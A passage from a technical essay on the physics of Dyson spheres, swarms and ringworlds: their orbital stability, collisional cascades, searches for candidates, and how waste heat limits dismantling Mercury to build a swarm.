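Rippert found another exception. If a ring wobbles like a spinning top, with its axis tracing a cone about 55 degrees from the central line, the pulls that restore and displace it almost cancel over each wobble. The gyroscopic effect of the spin can then keep the ring in place. In his simulations, such rings stayed stable for up to 1,000 orbital periods, but only if they spun at between about half and twice the orbital rate. A ringworld spins at forty times the orbital rate. His two-part ring would avoid this problem because its stationary part lowers the average spin, but the direction of gravity on the inhabited part would tilt back and forth by about 5%. He also assumed a perfectly rigid ring, and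 says that any known material would be extremely flexible at this scale.

### Why a shell drifts

In a complete shell, by contrast, the pulls along two opposite beams from the star cancel, because the area of shell each beam covers grows with the square of the distance, exactly as fast as the pull on each kilogram weakens. This is Newton's shell theorem, and it holds wherever the star is inside a uniform shell. The star therefore neither pulls the shell towards itself nor brings it back to the centre.

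A shell is therefore less precarious than a ring. A small push would make it drift at a constant speed with nothing to stop it, though at one metre per second it would take over 4,700 years to reach the Sun. The inside would also be a poor place to live because, by the same theorem, the shell's gravity would not hold anyone to its inner surface, and the Sun's gravity would slowly pull them off it.

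Starlight gives no net push to a closed shell that absorbs all of it, if the star shines equally in all directions, so it would not push an off-centre shell back into place. *On the possibility of the Dyson spheres observable beyond the infrared spectrum* (2018) notes that light pressure is higher on the nearer side of an off-centre shell. However, the nearer side also has less area for the same share of the star's light, so the two effects cancel.

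### McInnes's rings and shells around two bodies

McInnes showed in 2025 that a second massive body can change these results. He modelled two bodies, such as two stars or a star and a planet, in circular orbits around their common centre of mass, with a rigid ring lying in their orbital plane. The ring's mass was too small to affect the bodies. In a frame that rotates with them, the forces on the ring balance at seven positions. Five correspond to the Lagrange points, where a small object can keep pace with both bodies. In the other two, which exist only because a ring is hollow, the ring encloses one of the bodies.

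He tested what happens when the ring moves slightly away from these positions. A ring around the smaller body can be stable, oscillating instead of falling, only if that body has less than 0.44% of the total mass and the ring is neither too small nor too large. At the 0.44% limit, only a radius of about 0.46 times the distance between the two bodies works. The range of workable radii is wider if the smaller body is lighter.

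The Sun and Saturn meet the mass condition. A uniform ring around Saturn would be stable if its radius were between 0.14 and 0.67 times Saturn's distance from the Sun, or about 200 million to 960 million kilometres. Even the smallest such ring would be larger than Earth's orbit, and it would in effect orbit the Sun with Saturn inside it. If the ring were much smaller, Saturn's gravity would dominate and the ring would be unstable, as before.

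For a shell, the result is simpler and less restrictive. The enclosed body exerts no net pull on it, so the shell orbits the other body as if all its mass were at its centre, keeping pace with the body inside. If μ is the smaller body's share of the total mass, small disturbances grow or shrink at a rate λ that satisfies

λ⁴ + (1 + μ)λ² + μ(3 − 2μ) = 0.

The shell is stable only if both solutions for λ² are real and negative, because it then oscillates steadily. That requires 9μ² − 10μ + 1 to be positive, which is true when μ is less than 1/9. The size of the shell doesn't matter as long as it encloses only the smaller body. A shell around the larger body is always unstable, and one around both drifts.

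These results do not stabilise a ringworld or shell around the Sun, because the structure must surround the smaller of two bodies and the Sun is far heavier than any of its planets. A shell around the Sun could be stable only if the Sun had a companion more than eight times its mass, and a ring only if the companion were more than 225 times its mass. The ring result hardly applies to pairs of stars, since a body with a ring around it would have to be lighter than about five Jupiters if its partner were a Sun-like star. A shell could in principle surround a small red dwarf that orbits a star like the Sun.

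McInnes's analysis covers only small displacements and assumes that the structure stays rigid and that a ring keeps its orientation. He leaves material limits out of his calculation of the motion. Those limits would be worse for the ring around Saturn than for Niven's, because even the smallest stable ring there would need a specific strength about a third higher to provide Earth gravity.

### Steering instead of balance

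A passively stable structure returns to its place without sensors, fuel or maintenance. An unstable one can still stay in place if thrusters keep correcting its position, as in Niven's later novel *The Ringworld Engineers*. Drift is a weaker objection to a ringworld than lack of strength, because the motion is slow enough to measure and correct, and no physical law prevents the correction.

The thrusters would have to be enormous, though. With the ring one kilometre off centre, the Sun's unbalanced pull is only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. Niven gave his ring about the mass of Jupiter, less than half of Sandberg's estimate. For a ring of that mass, stopping the displacement from growing would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ newtons, the thrust of roughly 1.1 billion Saturn V Moon rockets. All the sunlight striking the ring would push with less than a fifth of that force. The force needed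 falls in proportion to the displacement and the ring's mass, so a lighter ring kept within a few metres of centre would need far less, but the system could never stop working for more than a few years.

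## Whether a swarm would survive its own collisions

A swarm avoids the stresses that would tear a ringworld apart or crush a shell, because its collectors are unconnected and each follows its own orbit. However, they could collide. Every ordinary orbit lies in a plane through the Sun's centre, so two circular orbits of the same size in different planes cross at two points. A swarm that catches sunlight in all directions needs orbits at every tilt. At Earth's distance from the Sun, collectors on orbits at right angles would collide at 42 kilometres per second.

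### How quickly a disordered swarm destroys itself

Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, worked out how long a "megaswarm", his term for any vast set of objects orbiting a star, would last without guidance. Suppose each cubic kilometre contains n collectors, which pass one another at a typical speed u, and two collectors collide if one crosses a target area A around the other. A collector then has a collision about once in every

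t = 1 / (nAu).

For a swarm on random orbits, in a shell as thick as its own radius, this becomes approximately

t = T / (2πF),

where T is the orbital period and F the covering fraction, the total area of the collectors divided by the area of the sphere they occupy. The size of the collectors has dropped out, because a million small ones present about the same total target as one large one. (Two equal discs touch when their centres are two radii apart, which makes collisions up to four times as frequent. Lacki's worked figures leave this out.) A thinner shell crowds the collectors together and shortens the time in proportion.

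At Earth's distance, T is one year, so each collector in a full swarm (F = 1) would have a collision about every 58 days. If the collectors were one kilometre across, the swarm would contain about 280 million billion of them and have tens of billions of collisions every second.

The swarm would not last 58 days, however, because every collision produces fragments that cause more collisions. Lacki assumed that it takes 100,000 joules per kilogram to shatter a collector, two and a half times the usual figure for today's satellites. At 30 kilometres per second, a fragment with 1/4,400 of a collector's mass carries enough energy to do this. A smaller one digs a crater and throws out about 440 times its own mass. In his simulations, the debris from the first collisions is too fine to shatter whole collectors, but some of the pieces it knocks loose are big enough. This chain reaction is a collisional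 cascade, and its duration is roughly

t / (1 + (u/s)^(5/3) / 80),

where s is 0.32 kilometres per second, a speed set by the collectors' strength. At Earth's distance the cascade is about 25 times faster than the collision time.

| Covering fraction at Earth's distance | Time between collisions for one collector | Time for a cascade to destroy the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58 days | 2.3 days |
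| 1% | 16 years | 8 months |
| 0.01% | 1,600 years | 60 years |
| One millionth | 160,000 years | 6,300 years |

Even the swarm in the last row would intercept about 20 million times as much power as humanity used in 2019. Collisions are therefore a much more urgent problem for a full swarm than for a small partial one.

Speed matters more than anything except the covering fraction. Doubling the speed cuts the cascade's duration to about a sixth. At Mercury's distance, where orbits are faster and shorter, a disordered full swarm would destroy itself in about six hours. Stronger materials would help, but Lacki estimates that no material held together by chemical bonds could survive impacts much above 11 kilometres per second.

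These are order-of-magnitude results. The model assumes that the swarm is uniform and that every object has the same strength, which Lacki calls clearly inadequate. It also relies on experiments with solid targets. A fragment might pass through a foil collector and leave only a hole, so a swarm of foil could break up more slowly.

### Putting the orbits in order

A sensible builder would not scatter collectors at random. Lacki prefers a series of circular belts, each with many collectors following one another around the same orbit. Each belt is slightly larger than the last and tilted slightly differently, so no two belts cross and collectors in neighbouring belts move in almost the same direction.

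A full swarm of this kind would fit, but the tolerances are tight. Square collectors one kilometre wide, packed edge to edge, would need about 300 million belts to match the area of a sphere at Earth's distance. In a shell as thick as its radius, the belts would be half a kilometre apart, which is possible for flat collectors that always face the Sun. An error of about a tenth of a millimetre per second in a collector's speed would carry it into the next belt. Larger collectors would loosen the tolerances, although size made no difference for random orbits. Collectors 1,000 kilometres wide would need only 300,000 belts and could tolerate errors of about 10 centimetres per second.

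Shade would be one source of such errors. Sunlight pushes on a collector, so one that passes behind another drifts relative to those still in sunlight. A day in full shadow changes the speed of a collector with a mass of 4 kilograms per square metre by about 10 centimetres per second. The builder would have to correct for this drift, but could predict it.

The belts make the first collisions gentle but do not delay them once the orbits become slightly disordered. They leave most of the shell empty and crowd the collectors into the rest, which cancels the delay that similar speeds would otherwise provide. Even gentle collisions are dangerous if the collectors bounce, because each bounce passes some sideways motion to the next belt. Lacki estimates that the whole swarm could become disordered within tens of collision times, which is a matter of years for a full swarm. Wide gaps between groups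 of belts would slow the process.

An abandoned swarm would become disordered however its builders had arranged it. Jupiter's gravity changes orbits at Earth's distance from the Sun over about 150,000 years. An orbit tilted by more than 39 degrees to Jupiter's gradually becomes long and narrow while its tilt shrinks, then changes back. Collectors on such orbits would cut through the rest of the swarm at high speed. Builders could leave out these orbits and still cover 63% of the sky as seen from the Sun, but because Jupiter's orbit is slightly elliptical, its gravity would disturb the remaining belts enough to make them cross.

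Even without Jupiter, a full swarm of habitats with a tonne of material per square metre would disrupt itself through its own gravity in about 7,000 years. A swarm of foil near the lower limit set by light pressure would take about nine billion years, but foil is more vulnerable to sunlight, and uneven heating can gradually shift its orbits. Lacki concludes that most swarms around stars would be destroyed within a few million years without maintenance.

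### What upkeep requires

Builders who remain present can correct the orbits with the pressure of sunlight, which takes no fuel. Lacki calculates that sunlight could change the speed of even a heavy habitat, at a tonne per square metre, by 140 metres per second every thousand years. A collector of 4 kilograms per square metre could change speed by up to 35 metres per second every year. Countering Jupiter's pull takes only a few centimetres per second a year, about a thousandth of that. The same collector could cancel an error of a tenth of a millimetre per second in about a minute and a half.

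Armstrong and Sandberg, who treated collisions as a minor problem for their Mercury plan, were therefore right about the energy, but reliability is a harder problem. If the collectors were one kilometre across and one in a million failed each year, more than 700 million would fail every day, and the swarm would have to avoid and collect each one. Lacki suggests robots that recycle wrecks into new collectors, or collectors that catch passing neighbours with tethers and throw each other back on course. Some material would still be lost, because sunlight pushes the finest dust away.

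Building the swarm might be more dangerous than operating it. At the Mercury plan's peak launch rate, losing a billionth of the cargo would add 10,000 tonnes of loose material every second.

These risks don't rule out a swarm that its builder continues to control. But a full swarm can never be left alone for long, and a fault shared by all its guidance systems could destroy it within years. Control would be much easier for a swarm that collected only a thousandth of the sunlight.

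### Bubbles that steady themselves

The reflectors in a Dyson bubble hover, so they have no orbits to cross, but nothing holds them in place. A reflector that balances at one distance from the Sun balances at every distance, so after a small push it keeps drifting. McInnes shows that the problem is worse close to the Sun, which no longer acts as a point of light there. Rays from its edges strike the reflector at an angle and push it less effectively. This loss shrinks as the reflector moves outward, so the push from light exceeds gravity and drives it further out. If the reflector moves inward, gravity exceeds the push from light and pulls it further in.

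The Sun's slow brightening is also a threat. Lacki estimates that it alone would clear an uncontrolled bubble from the solar system in about 100,000 years.

A dense bubble behaves differently because its reflectors dim the light for those behind them. A reflector that moves outward has more of the cloud between it and the Sun, so it receives less push and falls back. One that moves inward receives more and rises again. McInnes's equations imply that it bobs in and out with a period of

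T / √τ,

where T is the orbital period at that distance and τ is the cloud's optical depth, a measure of how much light it blocks. At an optical depth of 1, where 37% of the light gets through, a reflector at Earth's distance would take a year to complete each cycle. If the Sun brightened, the cloud would expand a little instead of blowing away.

The cloud's own gravity also helps to steady it, since a reflector that moves outward has more of the cloud's mass beneath it. McInnes finds that this effect would be enough by itself, but it is extremely weak for a bubble light enough for sunlight to support. By his formula, one oscillation at Earth's distance from the Sun would take about 55,000 years. In practice, shading would have to provide nearly all the stability.

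Light scattered inside the cloud of collectors can make it unstable, especially near the outer edge, where direct sunlight is weakest. In the model, collectors that absorb light equally on both sides would avoid this. The analysis covers only small displacements in a uniform cloud that extends all the way in to the star, where real collectors would melt. It shows that a self-stabilizing bubble is possible in principle, but nobody has a working design.

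McInnes also checked orbiting collectors one at a time and found that circular orbits are stable except in a narrow band where sunlight supports nearly all of the collector's weight, so it barely needs to orbit. The trouble with a swarm thus comes from the other collectors. He mentions that light pressure could reduce it by holding some orbits above or below the Sun, so that their planes are parallel and never cross. Only very light collectors could do this, because sunlight has to counter part of the Sun's pull.

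### What searches for Dyson spheres can show

If swarms are possible, other civilisations may have built some, and astronomers are still looking for their waste heat. The best-known recent search is Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden. In 2024 it identified seven candidates among about five million stars. All were M dwarfs, which are small, faint red stars, and all gave off more infrared light than expected. The excess would fit a partial swarm that captured roughly 7 to 17% of the star's output.

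Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined these seven and three similar stars. They found ordinary M dwarfs with no sign of youth, which is the usual reason a star is dusty and bright in the infrared, and could not clearly explain most of the signals. James Webb Space Telescope observations from July and September 2025 explain two of them. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, report that these observations show a distant galaxy about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from each star. The galaxies supply about 98% and 90% of the light at a wavelength of 15 micrometres. A swarm warm enough to match the original signal would have been too close to its star for even Webb to separate the two.

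WISE, the infrared satellite used for the original survey, had blurred each star and galaxy together. Korn told Dorminey (2026), in *NASA's Webb Telescope Rules Out Two New Dyson Sphere Candidates*, that sharper infrared surveys in the 2030s may solve this problem.

The team behind the 2024 search had judged such coincidences too rare to matter, but it estimated the risk only for the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that a star could be on that list because a galaxy behind it had made it look bright. Applied to all five million stars, the same rate gives about 60 coincidences, although other checks would have removed many of them. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) uses older data to look for background galaxies behind the remaining candidates,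 and Zackrisson and colleagues think such galaxies could explain all seven.

Finding no swarms would be weak evidence that they cannot be built, because searches are sensitive only to large ones. Natural dust can imitate a small one. Searches of whole galaxies have been even less sensitive. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2026), earlier searches based on colour could only set upper limits of about 50 to 80% of a galaxy's starlight.

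The rarity of swarms matters even more. Suppose that one star in 10,000 has a full swarm at some point in its ten-billion-year life, and that the swarm lasts three million years, in line with Lacki's estimate for abandoned ones. Among five million stars, astronomers would expect to see 0.15 swarms, so they would probably find none even though 500 of those stars have one at some point in their lives. Swarms maintained for billions of years would be easier to find, so their absence is somewhat better evidence that swarms can't be built, but it could also mean that civilisations are rare or have no use for so much power. A single confirmed swarm would prove that one can be built, but wouldn't show how long construction took.

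## How energy and waste heat limit the dismantling of a planet

The time it takes to build a swarm depends partly on how fast the builder can lift rock off a planet. Lifting rock takes energy, and the machines that lift it give off heat. At first the builder is short of energy. Later, when a vast area of collectors is beaming power down, the planet can't shed the heat fast enough. This heat problem is a more serious objection to the Mercury plan than the amount of energy the plan requires.

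### The energy bill

One kilogram needs GM/R joules to escape from a planet's surface, where G is the gravitational constant, M the planet's mass and R its radius. This energy falls as the planet shrinks, and the total for all the planet's material is its binding energy. The figures below treat each body as a uniform sphere.

| Body | Energy to lift the first kilogram | Binding energy | Time the Sun takes to emit that energy |
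|---|---|---|---|
| Ceres, the largest asteroid | 0.13 MJ | 7.5 × 10²⁵ J | 0.2 seconds |
| Moon | 2.8 MJ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ J | 5 minutes |
| Mercury | 9 MJ | 1.8 × 10³⁰ J | 80 minutes |
| Earth | 63 MJ | 2.2 × 10³² J | 7 days |
| Jupiter | 1,800 MJ | 2 × 10³⁶ J | 170 years |

Real machines waste energy, but dismantling Mercury would still take little energy compared with the Sun's output. If only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the total is 1.8 × 10³¹ joules, which the Sun emits in 13 hours.

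Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* reports a calculation that it would take 174 years to recover the energy spent on dismantling Mercury. Dividing the planet's binding energy by 174 years gives 3.3 × 10²⁰ watts, less than a millionth of the Sun's output, so the long recovery time is an objection only to a very small partial swarm. A full swarm that turned a third of the sunlight into useful power would recover the binding energy in about four hours.

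Energy is scarce only at the start of dismantling. Mercury itself receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and dismantling the planet with that power would take 335,000 years even with perfectly efficient machines. *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* estimates that breaking rock into its elements takes about 10 megajoules per kilogram. Even full overhead sunlight could therefore process only 2 or 3 centimetres of rock a day, without lifting any of it. Dismantling the planet faster requires beaming in power from collectors in orbit.

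### How heat sets a minimum time

Most of that power not used to lift rock becomes heat on the planet, and unless there is a better way to remove it, the planet's surface has to radiate it away. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* works out what would happen if the Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, became heat on Mercury. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, Mercury's surface of 7.5 × 10¹³ square metres would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate that much power.

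The Mercury plan never delivers that much power, but if nine tenths of its peak of about 9 × 10²³ watts turned into heat on the ground, the surface would still reach about 21,000 K. Temperature varies with the fourth root of power, so cutting the power by a factor of more than 400 lowers the temperature by less than a factor of five. According to the essay, iron and silicate rock boil at 3,000 K or less, and the most heat-resistant solid, tantalum hafnium carbide, melts at around 4,000 K.

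The builder would have to hold the power down to what the surface can radiate at a temperature the machines can stand. Suppose a fraction η of the power P goes into lifting and the rest becomes heat. The surface can get rid of that heat if

(1 − η)P = σAT⁴,

where A is the planet's surface area, T its temperature and σ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. The useful part of the power is ηP, so lifting material against a total binding energy E takes a time

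t = E(1 − η) / (ησAT⁴).

For all of Mercury, this gives the following times.

| Share of power that lifts rock (η) | 1,000 K | 2,000 K | 4,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 121,000 years | 7,600 years | 470 years |
| 50% | 13,000 years | 840 years | 53 years |
| 90% | 1,500 years | 93 years | 6 years |
| 99% | 140 years | 8 years | 6 months |

The essay uses 50%, which it calls generous. It concludes that heat would lengthen Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year estimate by decades to millennia, depending on how much heat the machinery can withstand.

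The 4,000 K column is implausible because the ground would boil at that temperature. At 2,000 K, much of the ground would be molten. Even 1,000 K, a dull red heat, is far too hot for ordinary electronics. If everything had to stay at 500 K, the 50% case would take more than 200,000 years, and sunlight falling on the planet would take up over half of the surface's capacity to radiate heat.

Refrigeration can ease this conflict. Machines at 500 K could pump their heat into radiators at 2,000 K. An ideal heat pump would need three joules of work for every joule it removed, so the radiators would have to shed four times as much heat. But each square metre would radiate 256 times as much as at 500 K, so the same radiator area could remove 64 times as much heat from the machines. The essay's objection to refrigerators, that their hot end would melt, applies only if the radiators get hotter than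 their material can withstand.

The formula also underestimates the time, because it keeps the surface area constant while the planet shrinks. Allowing for this makes the total time for a uniform planet five thirds as long, or about 22,000 years for Mercury at 1,000 K and 50%. The planet loses mass at a constant rate, because as it shrinks, the surface available to radiate heat and the energy needed to lift each kilogram fall in the same proportion. Under these conditions, Mercury would lose 470 million tonnes a second.

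Exponential growth therefore stops early. If nine tenths of the power becomes heat on the ground, the surface reaches 1,000 K when the collectors deliver 4.7 × 10¹⁸ watts. That is 250,000 times human energy use in 2019, but collectors covering less than a ten-millionth of the full sphere could supply it. The Mercury plan would pass this point between its fifteenth and twentieth years. After that, more collectors would not speed up the mining unless the builder found another way to get rid of the heat.

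### What the online debate got wrong

Readers of the 2013 paper debated overheating online, and some of their figures are still repeated. One commenter assumed that a tenth of a late-stage power of 10²⁴ watts became heat and calculated a surface temperature of 7,000 K. The correct figure is about 12,400 K, and the surface would be at 7,000 K if only 1% of the power were wasted. Mercury would boil at either temperature, and the commenter was right that the builder could prevent this only by cutting waste to a few hundredths of a percent. The commenter thought heat would make the project take a few orders of magnitude longer but would not rule it out.

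Another commenter claimed that the plan broke the second law of thermodynamics, because each square metre of Mercury would receive more power than each square metre of the Sun's surface emits. Mirrors and lenses can't concentrate sunlight that much. If they could, they would heat an object above the temperature of the Sun's surface, and an engine running between the two could produce work from nothing.

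Mirrors could deliver at most 4.7 × 10²¹ watts to Mercury, and the plan exceeds this limit by a factor of about 200. The commenter put the limit at about 10¹⁵ watts and claimed that the plan exceeded it by a factor of a billion. That limit is too low, since Mercury already receives 170 times as much power from ordinary sunlight. The commenter took the ratio of the Sun's radius to Mercury's to be half a million, when it is about 285.

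More importantly, as Sandberg replied, the limit does not apply to the plan, because the collectors would convert sunlight into another form of power before sending it on. Such a system can concentrate power without violating the second law of thermodynamics because the collectors give off waste heat. Laboratories on Earth regularly produce temperatures above that of the Sun's surface, using equipment that solar panels could power.

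The same commenter raised a much better objection by asking how machinery on Mercury could avoid melting. They estimated that it would need radiators with more than a billion times the planet's surface area, which is another overestimate. Radiating 10²⁴ watts takes about 240,000 times Mercury's surface area at 1,000 K and about 2,900 times at 3,000 K. These areas are enormous, but small enough to make extra radiators worth considering.

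### Moving the heat off the planet

The easiest way to limit the heating of Mercury is to do as little work as possible on its surface. Armstrong and Sandberg's budget leaves 81 megajoules per kilogram for processing and losses, but heat from a factory in orbit would never reach the planet. If the launchers are 50% efficient, as their paper assumes for those that would send out its interstellar probes, moving the processing to orbit cuts the heat left on the ground from 81 megajoules per kilogram to 9, which corresponds to moving from the top row of the table to the second.

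Further gains depend on the launchers and the receivers for the beamed power. Armstrong and Sandberg cite theoretical efficiencies close to 100% for coilguns, which accelerate cargo with a series of magnetic coils, but warn that actual efficiency never reaches the theoretical limit. If the launchers were nearly perfect and the receivers were 90% efficient, the most Bradbury hoped for, lifting each kilogram would leave about one megajoule of heat behind.

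The cargo might carry that heat away. Bradbury suggested launching molten rock in crucibles of sapphire or tungsten carbide, or freezing the outside of each load just long enough to launch it. Molten rock holds roughly 2 megajoules per kilogram more than cold rock, which seems like enough, but efficient solar cells have to stay much cooler than molten rock. If the cells were at 400 K and the rock at 1,500 K, an ideal heat pump would turn each megajoule of waste heat into 3.75 megajoules by the time it reached the cargo. Hot cargo would therefore help, but it could not carry away all the heat unless the receivers could run hot too.

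The planet has too little heat capacity to serve as the main heat sink. The radiators would probably take the most heat, followed by the cargo and then the planet itself, the reverse of the order Bradbury expected. Lifting Mercury's material at 50% efficiency releases over 5 megajoules of heat per kilogram on average, while warming it by 1,000 K absorbs only about half a megajoule per kilogram. Heat would also be slow to reach the interior, travelling only about 25 metres in a decade by the essay's figure for how fast it spreads through silicate rock. Bradbury was right that hot, soft rock would be easier to process.

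#### Radiators above the surface

Radiators raised well above the ground could shed far more heat. Panels that face one another absorb each other's heat, so the area of the array's outer boundary limits how much heat escapes, and that area grows with the square of the array's radius. An array ten times as wide as Mercury would shed heat a hundred times as fast. At 1,000 K and 50% efficiency, this would cut the dismantling time from 13,000 years to 134. An array 21 times as wide as Mercury would cut it to about 31 years, the same as the published schedule.

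At one kilogram per square metre, the panels for the smaller of these arrays would have a mass of about 7.5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, which launchers working at the heat-limited rate could lift in less than five hours. Supporting the panels and pumping coolant up to them would be harder. Bradbury's diamond-like stalks would grow from the bottom as the array expanded, and holes in the array would let the power beams through. The stalks would have to stand like towers because cables could not hang from orbit. The upper end of a hanging cable must keep pace with the ground, and Mercury turns so slowly that an orbit matching its rotation would be about 243,000 kilometres out, beyond the region where the planet's gravity dominates the Sun's.

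*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* suggests orbital rings instead. A band of material circles the planet faster than an ordinary satellite would, so it pushes outwards and holds up a stationary platform through magnetic bearings. The essay leaves open how much energy it would take to keep the rings stable.

Mercury's gravity dominates out to about 220,000 kilometres, or 90 times its radius. With radiators filling that region at 1,000 K, a builder could dismantle the planet in about two years at 50% efficiency. Waste heat therefore doesn't rule out a schedule of decades. But Bradbury's 11-day schedule would require about 2 × 10²⁴ watts for lifting alone. At 50% efficiency, it would also produce that much waste heat, over 50 times what those radiators could shed.

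#### Scoops, spin and vapour

Some proposals avoid putting powerful launchers on the ground. In one, machines toss rock a few hundred metres up, and a heavy satellite on a long, narrow orbit catches it in a scoop as it sweeps past. The satellite loses some of its momentum in carrying the rock away. About half the energy becomes heat, but the heat ends up in the satellite, which can radiate it into space. The impact at escape speed would release about 9 megajoules per kilogram of rock, several times the energy needed to melt it. The proposal leaves open how large the scoop would have to be to survive the impact and how soon it could be used again.

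In the Web of Stories interview, Freeman Dyson describes his proposal to dismantle a planet by making it part of a huge electric motor that spins it faster and faster until the equator flies off. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, explains that builders would lay conductors along the planet's lines of latitude, and a stream of generators in orbit would push against the resulting magnetic field. Earth would begin to lose material once its rotation period fell to about 100 minutes. He puts the energy needed to reach that speed at 4 × 10³⁰ joules, but the standard formula for rotational energy gives about ten times as much.

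If Mercury were spun faster and faster, it would start to break apart when it rotated once every 85 minutes or so, after absorbing energy equal to roughly a third of its binding energy. Spinning the planet apart could leave much of the waste heat in orbit, though Freitas does not estimate how much heat the currents and the planet's bulging would produce. The method may also be slow. Dyson's version would take tens of thousands of years for a planet like Jupiter, according to Armagh Planetarium's *Whatever happened to Dyson spheres*.

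Spinning Mercury with light pressure would waste much more energy. The essay calculates that the Sun's whole output, directed at one edge of the planet, would bring the equator to escape speed in 11 years. Light carries very little momentum for its energy, so only a few millionths of the energy would go into the spin. To stay below 1,000 K, the planet would need mirrors that absorbed no more than about a hundred-millionth of the light.

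Bradbury's last resort was to vaporise the planet and catch the vapour on a surrounding surface. Escaping vapour carries away heat, so the planet would boil away long before it reached 97,000 K. But the vapour releases heat when it condenses, about 6 megajoules per kilogram for iron. Bradbury considered a sphere 100,000 kilometres in radius that collected about a kilogram per square metre every second, and thought this conservative. At that rate, each square metre would have to be at about 3,200 K to radiate the heat from condensing iron. That is above iron's boiling point, so the sphere would need to be several times larger.

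### Many small bodies instead of one planet

Asteroids avoid much of the problem, as Eugene Leitl argued in his 1999 exchange with Bradbury, because they have more surface for their mass and much weaker gravity. For bodies of equal density, binding energy grows with the fifth power of the radius and surface area with the square, so the heat-limited dismantling time grows with the cube. At 1,000 K and 50% efficiency, the formula that gives 13,000 years for Mercury gives 15 years for Ceres, about 1,800 for the Moon, 250,000 for Earth and 19 million for Jupiter.

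The heat-limited rate of mass removal from a single body is

3ησT⁴ / ((1 − η)Gρ),

where ρ is its density. The radius has dropped out. As long as lifting accounts for most of the energy, a small asteroid can give up as many tonnes per second as a planet of the same density, and rocky asteroids do better than Mercury because they are less dense. A builder limited by heat should therefore work on many bodies at once, and the size of each hardly matters.

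Lifting a kilogram from Ceres takes only 0.13 megajoules, and digging and crushing the rock could easily take more. On smaller asteroids, digging and crushing would limit how fast the body could be dismantled. Weak gravity still helps with waste heat, because raw rock can easily be moved away and processed across a large volume of space, where each factory can have its own radiators.

The asteroid belt's disadvantages are weak sunlight and long distances. Sunlight there is about a fiftieth as strong as at Mercury, which slows early growth. As a compromise, the essay and Bradbury both suggest developing Mercury until it gets too hot, then using the power and equipment to mine asteroids. This works only with lighter collectors, because the belt can't supply the material the 2013 plan calls for, which is equal to half of Mercury's mass.

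### Why lighter collectors matter most

The heat-limited times for Mercury assume that the builder takes the whole planet apart. A full swarm at Mercury's distance with 10 grams per square metre needs 4.2 × 10²⁰ kilograms, about an eight-hundredth of Mercury's mass. Lifting it takes about 3.8 × 10²⁷ joules, or about 1/470 of the planet's binding energy. The share of energy is larger than the share of mass because the outermost rock takes the most energy per kilogram to lift. At 50% efficiency, the lifting produces an equal amount of waste heat. Mercury's bare surface radiates 4.2 × 10¹⁸ watts at 1,000 K, so the builder could lift the whole swarm in 28 years without towers, scoops or molten cargo.

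| Areal density of the collectors | Mass to lift | Time at 50% efficiency | Time at 10% efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kg/m² | 1.7 × 10²³ kg | 11,000 years | 100,000 years |
| 100 g/m² | 4.2 × 10²¹ kg | 280 years | 2,500 years |
| 10 g/m² | 4.2 × 10²⁰ kg | 28 years | 250 years |
| 1 g/m² | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ kg | 3 years | 25 years |

All the times are for a surface at 1,000 K. In the 28-year case, the swarm would grow by about 3.5% of its final size each year, so the first year's cargo would be enough to catch about 3.5% of the Sun's output.

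The 28 years is a minimum that depends on favourable assumptions. If only half the rock is usable and the builder launches all the rock to sort it in orbit, the time doubles to 57 years. Breaking the rock into its elements on the ground, at 10 megajoules per kilogram, would raise the time to about 90 years. The machinery would also have to work at red heat while removing about 18 centimetres of ground a day, and the calculation doesn't show that anyone could build such machines.

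Still, the critics' main result, that waste heat extends the work from decades to thousands of years, applies to heavy collectors built from a single planet with no added radiators. Making the collectors 400 times lighter would shorten the time by the same factor. When waste heat is included, Armstrong and Sandberg's cautious choice of heavy collectors becomes the assumption that adds the most time to their plan.

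### Earth's waste-heat ceiling

The same law applies on Earth, where a much smaller rise in temperature would do serious damage. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much direct heating a planet like ours could stand, leaving aside greenhouse gases. Earth warms until it radiates away both the sunlight it absorbs and the heat that people add. The rise in temperature ΔT is given by

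ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − a)S))^(1/4) − 1.

Here T₀ is the present average temperature of 288 K, Q the waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, S the sunlight arriving at Earth (1,360 watts per square metre) and a the fraction it reflects, about 0.3.

Balbi and Lingam use two warming thresholds. A rapid rise of about 6 K might make global biodiversity collapse, according to ecological models they cite. A rise of about 42 K could start a moist greenhouse, in which the planet gradually loses its water to space. By their formula, reaching the first threshold takes about 20 watts of waste heat per square metre, or 10¹⁶ watts over the whole planet, which is roughly 500 times present energy use. Reaching the second takes about 9 × 10¹⁶ watts.

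At 1% growth a year, energy use would reach the lower threshold in a little over 600 years and the higher one in about 840. An industry that started at the present level and doubled every year would reach them in 9 and 12 years. The paper also puts the most power such a planet could support at 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, a logarithmic measure of a civilisation's power use. That can't be right, because even 0.9 corresponds to only 10¹⁵ watts, which would warm Earth by about 0.6 K. The formula behind the estimate gives about 1.17, or 5 × 10¹⁷ watts.

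Solar panels on the ground add less heat than fusion or fossil fuels, because most of the sunlight they use would have warmed the planet anyway. Even perfectly black panels add only the 30% of sunlight that Earth would have reflected. Power beamed down from a swarm heats Earth as much as a fusion plant of the same output, because that energy would otherwise have missed the planet.

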